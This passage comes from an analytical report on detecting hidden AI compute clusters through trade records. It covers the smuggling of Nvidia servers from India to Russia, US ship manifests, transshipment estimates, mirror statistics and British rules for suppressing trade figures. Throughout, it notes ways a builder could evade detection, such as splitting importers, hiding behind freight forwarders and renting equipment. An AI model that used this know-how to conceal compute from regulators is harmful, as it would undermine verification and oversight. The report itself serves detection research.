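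There is therefore already enough second-hand and rented equipment to supply a site of 100 to 300 megawatts, and to start a much larger one. A gigawatt site could run on it for a year or two, as Abilene's substation partly did, but would probably need new turbines or transformers to keep running at that size. This applies mainly to countries with many old power plants and an active rental market. A builder in a country like Bhutan would have little to relocate and would have to import even used equipment.

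## Shipment records and the AI servers sent from India to Russia

Researchers found the Chinese transformers in Memphis by looking up individual shipments under the importer's name. Shipment records have also revealed a trade in servers with AI chips that the United States and the European Union restrict from sale to Russia.

### 1,111 servers from a drugmaker

Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) found in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, a Bloomberg investigation, that the Indian pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024. They used data from ImportGenius and NBD, two firms that track trade. All the servers were PowerEdge XE9680s, a model that holds eight AI chips. The data included specifications listing Nvidia's H100 for 998 of them, which makes 7,984 H100s. The other 113 could have held H100s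 too, but Dell also sells the model with AMD chips.

Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S., imported the servers. Lin and colleagues value the shipments at $300 million. The Edge Malaysia (2024), which republished the article, gives an average price of $260,000 per server. At that price, 1,111 servers cost $289 million, so the $300 million is probably rounded. The price is plausible, since eight H100s at the $30,000 each assumed earlier would cost $240,000 without the rest of the server.

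India was a transit point for the servers. Shipping documents for at least 834 of them listed Malaysia as the country of origin, and Indian import data showed 1,407 servers of the same model arriving from Malaysia between March and August. That is 296 more than Shreya sent to Russia, so these imports could account for all of its shipments. The extra servers may have stayed in India or left later. The documents listed a Dell subsidiary in India as the company that ordered the servers, and the Singapore branch of another subsidiary as the supplier. Bloomberg doesn't explain how Shreya got the servers.

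According to The Edge Malaysia, Shreya's first recorded non-medical export was $755,333 of computer hardware, sent in September 2022 to a Russian company called Lanprint. Shreya also sold to another Russian company, Silkway. The United States sanctioned both buyers in September 2023, two months after Shreya had stopped dealing with them. Shreya then turned to Main Chain, a company registered in January 2023 whose director had previously run a tourism agency and a tour operator. A second Indian exporter, Hayers Infotech, shared Shreya's Mumbai address. The two Indian companies together exported $434 million of technology to Russia after February 2022.

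Shreya didn't respond to Bloomberg or to a later invitation from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Main Chain didn't reply either. Dell said it had stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and that it acts against resellers who break its rules, sometimes by ending the relationship. Nvidia and AMD said they work with partners to comply with export controls. A senior Indian official told Bloomberg that India's exports of controlled goods fully comply with its laws and international obligations. India has not joined the Western sanctions, so the sales were legal there, and Shreya had little reason to hide them from Indian customs.

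All these figures come from Bloomberg's own analysis. They fit together well, but that doesn't prove the commercial data were complete.

### What the names add

The servers fall under HS 8471.50, the same code as Bhutan's mining computers. Totals for India's exports to Russia under that code could have shown a jump in value, and perhaps a unit price high enough to suggest AI servers, but not that the exporter was a drugmaker.

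Once analysts know who the exporter is, they can compare its sales with its own history instead of a whole country's baseline. Shreya sold $22 million of pharmaceuticals to Russia between January 2022 and August 2024, or about $0.7 million a month. Its server sales averaged $60 million a month, nearly 90 times as much, a difference large enough to notice without a statistical test.

The same approach could work for electrical and cooling equipment. If one company imports a cluster's main transformers, generators and chillers within a year, analysts could use its name to link purchases that trade totals list under separate codes. A cautious builder would prevent this by using a different importer for each type of equipment.

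The company names still don't reveal where the servers are. At about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 8,888 H100s would draw 11 to 12 megawatts, so at a single site they would form a cluster just above the minimum size that satellites reliably detect. But Main Chain describes itself as a wholesaler, and it could have sold the servers to dozens of customers across Russia without leaving a customs record.

Bloomberg was also fortunate to have informative product descriptions. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes a similar inquiry by the research firm WireScreen, which used trade data from the provider 52WMB. The data showed a Chinese reseller shipping semiconductors and servers to Russian companies, and included the names of the buyers but not the maker of the processors. WireScreen therefore could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted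 Nvidia chips, even though the reseller had advertised them.

### Where the records come from

Commercial trade data come from customs declarations and from manifests, the cargo lists that carriers file.

The United States makes part of its ship manifests public. U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* requires disclosure of the shipper, the importer or consignee (the party due to receive the goods), the general character of the cargo, the weight and the route. Under eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*, customs compiles the data daily and sells it on disc at production cost, with 22 fields per entry. Data firms such as Panjiva, Datamyne and ImportGenius make the entries searchable. The table compares these entries with the customs data in the Bloomberg case and with published totals.

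| | US ship manifest | Customs data in the Bloomberg case | Published monthly totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller and buyer | Both, unless confidential | Both | Neither |
| Goods | Short description | Server model, usually with the chip | Tariff code only |
| Value | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity | Packages and pieces | Servers | Items, for many codes |
| Weight | Yes | Not reported | For some codes |
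| Route | Ship, ports and arrival date | Origin and destination countries | Partner country, sometimes customs district |
| Final site | Only if the buyer's address is the site | No | No |

US manifests don't include a value or a tariff code, so an analyst has to estimate a transformer's capacity from its weight. This works better for one consignment than for a national total, which is more likely to mix large and small units. Mabee's *Database of Chinese Transformers* links a Vermont utility to a bill of lading (a carrier's receipt for the cargo) for "Power Transformers" weighing 78,147 pounds, or 35 tonnes. By the three-quarter rule, that is about 20 MVA if the cargo was one transformer, or 16 MVA in total if it was two equal ones.

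India's rules on releasing shipment records have changed several times. In 2004 the government allowed customs to publish daily lists of imports and exports with descriptions, quantities and values, according to TPM Consultants' *Availability Of Import Data* (2026). Private firms also supplied the data, and competitors could use it to learn each other's customers and prices. The government ended the daily lists in 2016, but its statistics office still sold data on individual transactions.

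Since March 30, 2022, anyone in India who publishes the value, classification or quantity of a trader's goods in a way that identifies the trader has risked up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 50,000 rupees, about $650. The law exempts disclosures that another law requires or the trader authorizes (lawx.in's *Section 135AA of The Customs Act, 1962*). The government's original proposal was broader and drew criticism, and Parliament limited it to data that reveal the trader's identity (Khaitan & Co's *Union Budget 2022* (2022)). An offender can avoid prosecution by paying 100,000 rupees, about $1,250, according to PTI's *Finance Ministry makes unauthorised publication of export-import data compoundable offence* (2022).

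TPM Consultants write that private firms could no longer supply Indian data after this change. Yet Bloomberg had records from 2024 that named Shreya. Some of these records may have come from Russia, because the Indian law covers only information that traders give to Indian customs. But Bloomberg also cites Indian import data, without explaining how the data firms obtained it. The small penalty may not deter a seller, especially one abroad. Still, an investigator can't count on this source remaining available.

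The European Union, China and Japan have no public equivalent of the US manifests. Some of their trade appears in the trading partner's public records, as when a Chinese transformer arrives in Houston by ship. A Japanese transformer sent to Germany would leave no public shipment record in either country.

### Trucks, trains and aircraft

The US rules make ship manifests public but not those of trucks or trains, which probably carry nearly all the transformers from Mexico and Canada. Mexico alone supplies 34 percent of US transformer imports by value, so the public manifests may miss more than a third of the total. If the August 2026 order on foreign grid equipment leads data-center builders to replace Chinese suppliers with Mexican ones, their purchases will no longer appear in the manifests.

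Air cargo is missing from public US shipment records because of a drafting error and a failed lawsuit. In July 1996 Congress extended the disclosure rule to aircraft, with support from manufacturers who wanted to find counterfeit goods. The Intercept (2020) reports that airline lobbyists objected as soon as the bill became law. That October, Congress passed a correction that called for deleting a phrase no longer in the statute, and the published code now refers to a "vessel vessel or aircraft manifest". Panjiva sued for the aircraft records along with ImportGenius, one of Bloomberg's data suppliers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against them in *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020), holding that only the manifests of waterborne vessels have to be public.

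This makes the US manifests more useful for tracking transformers than chips. AI servers are valuable enough to ship by air, but a 100-tonne transformer from Asia almost has to come by sea.

### Confidentiality, forwarders and vague descriptions

An importer can have its name and address removed from the public manifest data for two years at a time, and can have its suppliers' names removed as well. The eCFR rules don't require the importer to show that disclosure would cause harm. International Trade Today quotes the customs agency as saying that emailed requests typically took 60 to 90 days to process before the agency introduced an online form. Accredited journalists may still copy these names from the manifests but may not publish them.

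The goods, weight and port stay public even when the buyer's name is confidential. A confidential buyer of office chairs is hard to trace because thousands of entries look similar, but few 100-tonne transformers arrive at any one port. An investigator who sees a transformer listed without a buyer's name at least knows when and where to start asking.

A freight forwarder can hide the buyer without a confidentiality request. Forwarders often book space with a shipping line in their own name, so the shipping line's bill of lading names the forwarder. A second bill, between the forwarder and its customer, names the buyer. Freight consolidators have worried about the release of information from this second bill, and in the U.S. Customs Service's *Vessel cargo manifest information; confidentiality protection*, they ask for permission to request confidentiality on behalf of importers. The current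 rules still require the request to come from the importer or consignee, or its own representative.

A contractor's name on a manifest may also not be enough to tell whether a transformer is for a wind farm or a data center. Mabee's database links one transformer to the contractor M.A. Mortenson and a wind farm in Roma, Texas, but Mortenson also built the substations at Abilene.

The description may not help, because the law requires the release of only the "general character of the cargo". "Power transformers" is relatively informative, though it omits the rating and voltage, and a shipper might write just "electrical equipment". Manufacturers sometimes publish the missing details. *Complaint and Petition* (Mabee, 2021), a filing to the US energy regulator, collects announcements from the website of the Chinese manufacturer Jiangsu Huapeng. One announcement, for a 610 MVA transformer, gives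 the rating and voltage but does not name the American customer.

### The transformer that went to Sandia

Another Jiangsu Huapeng transformer shows how much a government can know about a shipment that outsiders can't. In September 2017 the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a federal agency that sells and transmits electricity, ordered the nearly $3 million, 500,000-pound (227-tonne) transformer for a substation at Ault, Colorado. According to VICE's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*, the manufacturer shipped it from Shanghai to Houston in August 2019. Before the ship docked, WAPA told the company to cancel delivery and installation. It then took the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico.

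Behr and Vasquez (2020) report in *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector* that the Energy Department wanted the transformer tested for malware. News reports called this a seizure, but some of their sources rejected the word because the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA) belongs to the department. The manufacturer's representative also rejected it because WAPA had paid in full. Mabee quotes a former White House official who said in 2021 that the laboratory had found hardware that would let someone in China switch the transformer off. No public evidence confirms this claim.

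The government had bought the transformer, so it did not need customs records to find it. It knew the specifications, the factory, the ship and the intended site, and it could change the destination while the transformer was still at sea.

An outsider could have worked out part of this. Public US trade totals compiled by Mabee show 34 Chinese transformers above 10 MVA in 2019, 25 of them above 100 MVA. By the three-quarter rule, the 227-tonne transformer would be rated at about 240 MVA, so it was probably one of the 25. The totals also show 257 Chinese transformers for 2009 to 2018, which is consistent with an Energy Department counterintelligence official's statement in 2019 that more than 200 had arrived in the previous ten years.

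A ship manifest should also have listed the manufacturer, weight, port and arrival date, and perhaps WAPA's name. Contract records gave the intended site. Mabee obtained the winning bid for a WAPA transformer through a freedom of information request, which was possible only because the buyer was a public agency. The best public clue to the diversion was another contract, which WAPA agreed to on September 25, 2019, about a month after the transformer went to Sandia. It was a $6.1 million purchase of a reactor and two transformers, one of them for Ault, with "Croatia" as the place of performance. Anyone comparing the two contracts could have suspected that the Chinese transformer had never reached the substation.

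None of these records indicated that the transformer was going to Sandia. The journey from Houston was domestic, so it produced no customs declaration. The Wall Street Journal revealed the destination in May 2020, nine months after the voyage, citing people with knowledge of the matter, according to Global Times' *Chinese transformer provider clarifies foreign media report* (2020). VICE then investigated for two months but did not establish what had happened to the transformer.

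### Following a heavy load

Large transformers are still much easier to follow than servers. Roll Call's *Transformers Expose Limits in Securing U.S. Power Grid* (2014) quotes a report that they weigh up to 800,000 pounds, or 363 tonnes, and that manufacturers build each one for its substation. Few ports, cranes and vehicles can handle such a load. Jiangsu Huapeng's representative told VICE that the company had planned to use a particular kind of railcar for the last leg, at a cost of a couple of hundred thousand dollars. Moving a transformer this heavy by road requires permits and a planned route. The hauler, the railway, the port and the state's transport officials all know where it is going, and anyone along the road can photograph it.

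Shreya's 1,111 servers, at roughly 110 kilograms each, would weigh about 120 tonnes in total, half as much as the one transformer. Shreya could split them among ordinary flights and trucks, and the Russian importers could do the same after arrival. The servers are also easier to divert because they work in any building with enough power and cooling, whereas a buyer diverting a custom-built transformer has to find or build a substation with the right voltages.

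The advantage applies only to the largest equipment. A 2.5 MVA unit transformer weighs about 7 tonnes and fits on an ordinary truck. A builder could also replace the three 80 MVA main transformers with fifteen of 10 MVA, as in the earlier example. Each would weigh about 21 tonnes, close to the limit for a normal truckload, and could be moved without closing a road.

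## The 2026 White House report on transshipment and the use of mirror statistics

Public shipment records cover only some countries and routes, so an investigator often has to work out a transformer's journey from the published totals of two or three governments. This is harder when the transformer passes through an intermediate country. If a Chinese factory ships a transformer to a dealer in Malaysia, who resells it to a hidden cluster in another country, China's export figures may show only a sale to Malaysia.

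Trade officials call such routing transshipment. It is legal unless someone declares a false country of origin, usually to avoid a duty. In August 2026 the White House published *The Great Transshipment Scam*, which tries to measure how many Chinese goods reach the United States this way. An investigator looking for rerouted transformers would use much the same methods, though the report does not concern computing.

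### How the White House infers rerouting

After the United States put duties on Chinese goods in 2018, China's share of US imports fell and the combined share of more than 40 other countries rose. The White House thinks the two trends match too closely to be a coincidence. But shares have to add up to 100 percent, and the list includes Canada, Mexico, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and Vietnam, which supply most of what the United States buys outside China. Their combined share therefore had to rise when China's fell, even if no goods were rerouted.

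The five estimates in dollars are better evidence. Two come from the government's Council of Economic Advisers and Commerce Department. The other three come from Goldman Sachs and the supply-chain analysis firms Exiger and Altana.

| Source | Billions of dollars a year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 40 | Rerouted trade, from a statistical model of 2023 product flows |
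| Council of Economic Advisers | 60 | Rounded midpoint of 34.2 to 89.6, from a screen of products and countries |
| Exiger | 75 | Midpoint between 51.1 in flagged shipments and an upper bound of about 100 |
| Commerce Department | 109 | Fall in imports from China across 459 six-digit codes in 2025 |
| Altana | 303 | Goods that pass through a facility in a third country |

The White House acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable. Commerce's $109 billion includes goods that American buyers now get from genuine factories elsewhere, and Altana's $303 billion may include shipments routed for ordinary logistical reasons. The White House calculates from these estimates that the Treasury loses between $10 billion and more than $100 billion a year in duties.

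The Council of Economic Advisers flags a product and a third country if four conditions hold: the product faced one of the 2018 duties, China's share of US imports of it fell, China's share of the third country's imports of it rose, and the third country's share of US imports of it rose. The broad version of the method then counts the smaller of China's exports to the third country and that country's exports to the United States. The narrower version counts only the third country's gain in market share since the duties. The White House describes the narrower version as more central. That version produces the $34.2 billion at the bottom of the range, but the headline figure is $60 billion.

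Ordinary trade can meet all four conditions. Suppose Mexican factories make 100 transformers a year and sell 60 to the United States and 40 at home. After the United States imposes a duty on Chinese transformers, the factories sell 90 to the United States, and Mexican buyers replace the missing 30 with Chinese ones. No transformers have been rerouted, but the broad method counts 30, the smaller of Mexico's imports from China (30) and its exports to the United States (90). The narrower method also counts 30 if total US imports stay the same.

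Commerce ran a stricter test on individual transactions, counting goods only if the same local region imported a product from China and exported a product with the same eight-digit code to the United States in the same quarter. The total for Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025 was $67 billion. The test could still count the 30 transformers if the factories and their Mexican customers were in the same region. Exiger also checks whether a factory has the equipment to make what it claims to export, and treats a stay of under 90 days in the third country as a sign that the goods only passed through. The factory check is the most useful for transformers, because a plant that can build an 80 MVA unit needs heavy cranes and a high-voltage test hall.

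### Factories that really moved

The main alternative explanation is that production has moved. *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (Curtis, 2026) reports that companies responded to the first duties by shifting some manufacturing out of China, often into Chinese-owned factories in Vietnam, Cambodia and other countries. Curtis considers it unclear how much of the change in US imports is illicit, and the White House concedes that some of it is legitimate.

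The White House's definition of "China-linked goods" blurs the distinction, because goods can qualify through Chinese ownership, financing or components. A transformer from a Chinese-owned factory in Mexico could count as China-linked even if Mexico is its correct customs origin. US rules on origin also rest on case law rather than a precise statute, so two honest importers could disagree about the origin of a transformer with a Chinese core and Mexican windings.

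Trade data can partly distinguish rerouting through a third country from new production there. Rerouting should raise the country's imports of finished transformers, while a new factory should raise its imports of electrical steel, copper wire and insulated terminals. This is an inference from how factories work, and the White House does not report this comparison for transformers.

The office that produced the report also has a reason to prefer large estimates, because it wants tougher enforcement. It is the office of Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, and the report measures evasion of the administration's own tariffs. Navarro called the report "a warning to the world", according to Curtis. His office does admit that the administration's differing tariff rates increase the incentive to cheat and that nobody can yet measure the net effect of the administration's policies.

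### Electrical equipment from Mexico and other hubs

The White House pairs foreign regions with competing American ones. It lists Mexico's Guanajuato–Querétaro corridor as a potential staging point for goods under headings 8501 to 8504, which cover transformers as well as electric motors, generators and phone chargers. It gives no dollar figure for the corridor or for transformers. It pairs the corridor with motor and component production around Detroit, Grand Rapids and Indianapolis, so large transformers were probably not the main concern.

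The list links Vietnam's Ho Chi Minh City to heading 8536, which covers switches and fuses for up to 1,000 volts. The cluster's medium-voltage panels and high-voltage breakers fall under other headings. The list also links India to pumps and compressors, Costa Rica to motor and generator parts, and the Dominican Republic to cables with connectors. Chillers and coolant distribution units are not on the list, which the White House describes as illustrative.

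False origins would matter most to an analyst who follows imports from China as a sign of data-center construction. The White House puts the average US tariff on Chinese goods at about 50 percent and uses gaps of 25, 35 and 45 points between that rate and the rates on other countries. With those gaps, an importer who declared a false origin for a $2 million transformer would save $500,000 to $900,000, though the duty on a particular transformer may differ. The August 2026 order on foreign grid equipment may give importers another reason to hide a Chinese origin. But false origins don't affect an analyst who adds up imports from all countries, because a transformer falsely declared as Mexican still counts as one transformer in the US total.

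### The Detective Border

The White House proposes to detect falsely declared origins with an AI system that it calls the "Detective Border". The system would combine shipment data, past routes, company ownership and factory capacity, compare different countries' records of the same trade, and direct customs officers to the most likely offenders. Port scanners would be used to detect cargo that does not match its declaration.

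U.S. Customs and Border Protection already uses machine learning to select shipments for inspection, detect anomalies and examine container scans. It is less clear whether the platform combining these tools exists yet, because the White House describes it partly in the present tense and partly as still under development. Curtis writes that the administration is developing it, and Chirls (2026), in *Customs to fight this growing trade fraud with AI ‘detective border’*, calls it a proposed system. The White House reports that in the 526 days after the inauguration, customs found discrepancies in 323,677 shipments it had already released, up from 93,744 in the same length of time before the inauguration. It attributes the increase to existing powers.

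Executive Order 14411, signed on June 3, 2026, calls for importers to disclose more about their owners and affiliates, though customs has not fully implemented it. These disclosures could help the US government connect an importer like xAI's CTC Property to its parent company. The rest of the system would do less to find a hidden cluster, since a builder who declares a transformer truthfully and pays the duty creates no discrepancy.

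### Two records of the same shipment

Outsiders can compare countries' records too, using mirror statistics. Let *I* be the imports that one country reports from a partner, and *X* the exports that the partner reports to that country. The published gap is

*G = I − X*

An exporting country and an importing country almost never report the same figure for the trade between them. In an example from Harvard Growth Lab's *When Numbers Diverge*, one country reports $603 million of exports and its partner reports $1.1 billion of imports.

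The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019) is a guide to removing the ordinary causes of such gaps. In slightly simplified form, its correction is

*Remaining gap = (I − F − T − H) − (X − E)*

*F* is the freight and insurance included in the import value. *T* is the value of goods that arrived in this period but left in an earlier one, minus the value of goods that left in this period and have not yet arrived. *H* is the value of the partner's goods that came through other countries, and *E* is the value of foreign goods that the partner re-exported.

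Exporters usually report the value of goods at their own border, while importers usually add freight and insurance. In *BACI*, Gaulier and Zignago (2010) estimate that this adds 3.3 percent on average. Their estimate for each trade flow depends on distance, whether the countries share a border or are landlocked, and the product's typical price per tonne. They could not infer freight costs directly from the gap between the two countries' reported values, because it exceeded 100 percent in over half of the six-digit product comparisons. A large transformer probably costs more than average to ship relative to its value. An analyst can avoid correcting for these costs by comparing the number of transformers instead of their value.

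**Shipping time.** Almost all sea cargo arrives within a month, according to *Reflecting Methodological Causes of Bilateral Asymmetry for the Forthcoming Revision of IMTS* (Muryawan, Nyirongo and colleagues, 2021). On the route from China to the US West Coast, goods that leave in about the last 12 days of a month begin to appear in the next month's imports. The effect on a large total is small. Statisticians estimate it at $234 million, or 0.5 percent, of Canada's 2016 imports from China.

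The largest correction is often for the difference between a good's country of origin and the country that dispatched it. Suppose a South Korean factory sells a transformer to a dealer in Singapore, who later sells it to a buyer in Australia. South Korea records an export to Singapore, but Australia records an import from South Korea, because the UN's trade manual recommends listing imports by country of origin. The Australian import then has no matching South Korean export. Canada's 2016 imports from China exceeded China's reported exports to Canada by $21.3 billion, and $20.7 billion of Chinese goods had come through other countries, mainly the United States.

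The correction works only if the importing country also publishes the country of dispatch. Muryawan and colleagues found that 63 countries had supplied both to the UN. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Towards the new IMTS* (2025), a draft of the next manual recommends that all countries record both for imports.

Two customs offices may put the same goods under different codes, and the formula has no term for this. One might record a transformer's radiators under the transformer's code, while the other records them as parts. An analyst can add neighboring codes together, such as 8504.22 and 8504.90, and see whether the gap shrinks, but this makes the baseline larger and includes more unrelated goods.

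A country's exports may include re-exports, which are foreign goods it imported earlier. The next importer lists these goods under the country that made them. Muryawan and colleagues report that US figures for exports to Mexico in 2014 were $45.3 billion higher than Mexico's figures for imports from the United States. Removing $47.6 billion of re-exports and adding $9.7 billion of US goods that came through other sellers reduced the gap to $7.4 billion. The same corrections for 2010 turned a US excess of $18.2 billion into a Mexican excess of $9.1 billion, so the corrections introduce errors of their own.

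The UN guide's figures for Canada and China in 2016 show how differently the method works across products. A positive gap means the importer reported more than the exporter.

| Flow | Importer reports | Exporter reports | Published gap | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All goods, China to Canada | $48.6 billion | $27.3 billion | $21.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Mobile phones, China to Canada | $3,329 million | $1,362 million | $1,967 million | $687 million |
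| Game consoles, China to Canada | $500 million | $804 million | −$304 million | −$590 million |
| Light vehicles, Canada to China | $6 million | $548 million | −$542 million | −$1 million |
| Durum wheat, Canada to China | $213 million | $0 | $213 million | $204 million |

Nearly all the vehicles were re-exports. The gap for game consoles almost doubled after correction, and the gap for wheat has not been explained. When a gap remains unexplained, the UN guide advises statisticians to check the original declarations and, if necessary, call the companies, which outsiders usually cannot do. The small gap for all goods therefore does not indicate how closely the figures for a single product will match.

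### Three transformers at the turn of the year

Timing matters far more in a small trade flow. Suppose one country normally buys one $2 million transformer a year from another, and freight and insurance add 5 percent. In late November 2026, the exporter also ships the cluster's three main transformers, which cost $6 million. They arrive in early January 2027.

| Year | Exports reported | Imports reported | Gap |
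|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $8.0 million (4 units) | $2.1 million (1 unit) | −$5.9 million |
| 2027 | $2.0 million (1 unit) | $8.4 million (4 units) | $6.4 million |
| Both years | $10.0 million (5 units) | $10.5 million (5 units) | $0.5 million |

An analyst who looks only at 2026 would conclude that three transformers had disappeared in transit, while one who looks only at 2027 would find imports more than four times as large as exports. Both gaps result from the shipping delay, and adding the two years together leaves only the difference due to freight and insurance. In the trade between China and Canada, a delay in $6 million of goods would have changed the annual total by about 0.01 percent.

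A reconciled dataset hides the false gap but creates a different problem. CEPII's *BACI*, a dataset from a French research center, combines both countries' reports into one figure for each product and year. It first removes an estimate of freight and insurance from the import value. It then takes a weighted average,

*reconciled value = w × X + (1 − w) × I*

where *I* is now the import value without freight, and *w* is larger if the exporter's figures usually agree better with those of its other partners. With equal weights, the example gives $5 million in each year, or two and a half transformers. The cluster's purchase has become two moderately busy years, and the disagreement that might have prompted a question has vanished.

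BACI is more useful where a country publishes nothing, because BACI then relies on the partner's figure alone. Re-exports remain a weakness. The version Gaulier and Zignago describe drops Hong Kong and US re-exports because their final destination is unknown. The OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) describes a dataset that instead assigns re-exports to the countries that made the goods. This helps an analyst find where a transformer was made, but it removes the trading hub from the record.

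### A gap that remains

Suppose that over two years China reports exporting two large transformers to country D and 15 to a trading hub. The hub reports importing all 15 and re-exporting 12 of them to D. Country D reports importing two from China and none from the hub.

China's figures match both D's and the hub's. D recorded no imports from the hub to match the hub's 12 exports to D, but that alone is not suspicious, because D should list Chinese transformers under China even if they came through the hub. The problem appears only when the analyst combines all three countries' figures and finds that D should have recorded 14 Chinese transformers but recorded two.

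The usual corrections do not explain this gap. Comparing units instead of values avoids differences caused by freight and insurance, and including three more months of D's imports allows for shipping time. The analyst has already accounted for re-exports and checked D's figures by both country of origin and country of dispatch. If each missing transformer weighs 100 tonnes and D recorded them under a different code, its imports under that code should be 1,200 tonnes higher, but the analyst finds no such increase.

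Twelve 80 MVA transformers could supply four of the 100-megawatt clusters, so the gap would justify a search, but it would not prove that D had hidden anything. The hub may have recorded the wrong destination, or D may have withheld the figure or made a mistake. Some countries also leave free zones out of their trade statistics, as Muryawan and colleagues explain, and a developer might choose such a zone for a data center that is not secret.

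Few analysts will have figures this complete, because getting them requires the hub to publish the origin of its re-exports. The draft UN manual encourages this, but less firmly than it recommends recording the country of dispatch. Without the origin, the analyst would see 15 transformers enter the hub but could not tell which of its 12 re-exports were Chinese.

### What weight changes

The White House report does not cover heavy cargo separately, so the distinction drawn here between a large transformer and a container of pumps is inferred. By the three-quarter rule, a 200-tonne transformer is rated at about 200 MVA, and at the earlier reference price it costs $5 million. A tariff gap of 35 percentage points would save its importer $1.75 million. That gives the importer a strong motive to declare a false origin, but little reason to unload the transformer on the way. Unloading does not change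 its legal origin, and it requires a second heavy lift, creates more port records and adds another risk of damage to a machine that took years to arrive.

A dishonest exporter could leave the transformer on the ship and change only the papers. But almost every cargo ship carries a transponder that broadcasts its position, as Muryawan and colleagues note. If a transformer is declared as Malaysian but its ship came straight from Shanghai, customs has a good reason to ask for the factory's test report. Ship tracks could also help trace the 12 missing transformers. An investigator could list the few ports in country D that can unload such heavy cargo, then look for heavy-lift ships that called there after leaving the hub.

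Land routes are an exception. A Chinese transformer could arrive at a Mexican port and continue to Texas by rail, and the buyer might have an ordinary reason for that route. Transformers of 10 MVA are another, because they can travel by normal truck.

Rerouting the rest of the cluster's equipment would be much easier. Switchgear panels and pumps fit into ordinary containers, and a 20-tonne chiller can travel on an open frame of the same length. Busy container ports handle thousands of boxes a day, and a warehouse in a free zone can repack and relabel their contents without special equipment. The White House names free zones such as Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates and Port Klang in Malaysia as places where this can happen. The codes for pumps and chillers are so broad that a gap between two countries' figures would rarely distinguish a rerouted order from the many ordinary errors in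 the same row.

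## Withheld and late figures in Britain and the United States

One innocent explanation for the 12 transformers that seemed to vanish between a trading hub and country D was that D had withheld the figure. Statistical offices withhold figures under published rules, usually to protect a company. They also publish figures weeks after the goods arrive and sometimes correct mistakes years later. Britain publishes its rules for withholding figures and a list of the affected products. The United States withholds less, but its government shutdown in autumn 2025 delayed the figures by more than a month.

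### How a British importer hides a purchase

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, compiles Britain's trade figures. Its *Suppressions policy* describes a "passive" system, in which HMRC publishes every row, even one that reveals a single company's business, unless a company or a government department asks it not to. The usual standard for British official statistics is an "active" system, in which statisticians hide such rows automatically.

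A company that wants suppression sends HMRC its name, its tax number and its reason for thinking the figures expose it. It may be the only importer of a product, the only one buying it from a particular country, or the only one using a particular port. HMRC checks the company's share of the trade and decides how much to hide. A company can also request suppression for a product it expects to trade in, so a builder could apply before its first transformer arrives. HMRC reviews every suppression once a year.

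HMRC suppresses trade figures at three levels, and the numbering is confusing because level 1 hides the most and level 2 the least. *Examples of each suppression type* (2021) uses a product that Britain exports to France, Germany, Japan and the United States, with 10 units worth 1,000 going to each. Without suppression, HMRC publishes all four rows and a total of 40 units worth 4,000. At level 2 it publishes only the total units and value, at level 3 only the total value, and at level 1 nothing.

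Suppose a builder imports the cluster's three main transformers from South Korea for $6 million, in a month when one other buyer imports a smaller transformer from Turkey for $1.5 million. Only level 1 would hide the imports entirely. At level 2, an analyst would still see four transformers worth $7.5 million, but not where they came from. At level 3, the count and weight would disappear too, but the analyst could still estimate about 300 MVA from the value, using the earlier reference price of $25,000 per MVA.

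HMRC also withholds the six-digit and four-digit totals that contain the product, so an analyst can't use them to work out the figure. If subtraction could still reveal it, HMRC withholds the figure for a second product, which it calls a mask, in the same group.

Even then, some of the trade remains visible. HMRC's *Customs Data Files* (2021) explains how suppressed trade appears in the files that analysts download. HMRC replaces the product code with a pseudo code made from the two-digit HS chapter and a three-digit group in the UN's Standard International Trade Classification, but leaves the country, port, quantity and value unchanged. The Korean transformers would appear under 990857710, the pseudo code for electrical power machinery in chapter 85. An analyst would see that South Korea had sent Britain something in that group, mixed with goods from whichever product code HMRC had chosen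 as the mask. If that code contained mostly phone chargers, the value would reveal little, but a few hundred tonnes arriving at a heavy-cargo port might still stand out.

### No transformers on the list

HMRC's *Suppressions for latest published month* lists no transformers, turbines, switchgear or chillers. It lists no products from chapter 84, so pumps and coolant distribution units are also absent. Its only two codes from chapter 85 cover radar and radio remote controls. The newest entries took effect in January 2022, so the list may not include more recent suppressions.

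Most of the entries are chemicals, explosives, aircraft, ships and weapons, but some are more ordinary. HMRC withholds the countries and ports for imports of common Portland cement, for example. A transformer importer could plausibly qualify too, and transformers are probably absent because no importer has successfully asked for their details to be withheld.

A secretive builder has a good reason not to ask HMRC to suppress its trade figures. HMRC updates the public list whenever it grants a new suppression, and each entry gives the product, the direction of trade, the level of suppression and the month it takes effect. If large transformers appeared on the list for the first time, an analyst would know that one company probably dominated some part of the trade. An unsuppressed monthly figure showing three transformers would attract less attention.

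Government departments can ask HMRC to withhold trade figures on the grounds that publishing them would harm the national interest. HMRC calls this strategic suppression. Its *Overseas trade in goods statistics methodology and quality report* gives the example of military goods, which HMRC suppresses at the request of the Ministry of Defence. Tanks are suppressed at level 3, so HMRC still publishes the total value of British tank imports. A department building a secret cluster could make the same request for transformers. HMRC's list of suppressed goods doesn't distinguish strategic suppressions from commercial ones, so an analyst would have to guess who had requested the suppression.

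The British figures exclude some hired or leased goods without any request. The goods must stay for no more than 24 months, nobody may process them, and their ownership can't change. A builder could therefore rent foreign generators for nearly two years without their appearing in the figures. For trade with the EU under the old reporting system, which still covers Northern Ireland, statisticians can also accept a simplified code for the components of a "complete industrial plant" worth more than €3 million. Transformers and switchgear would both be recorded under 9880 85 00. The definition includes plants that provide services, so a data center might qualify, but few importers use the code, so using it would stand out.

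### One maker and one shipment

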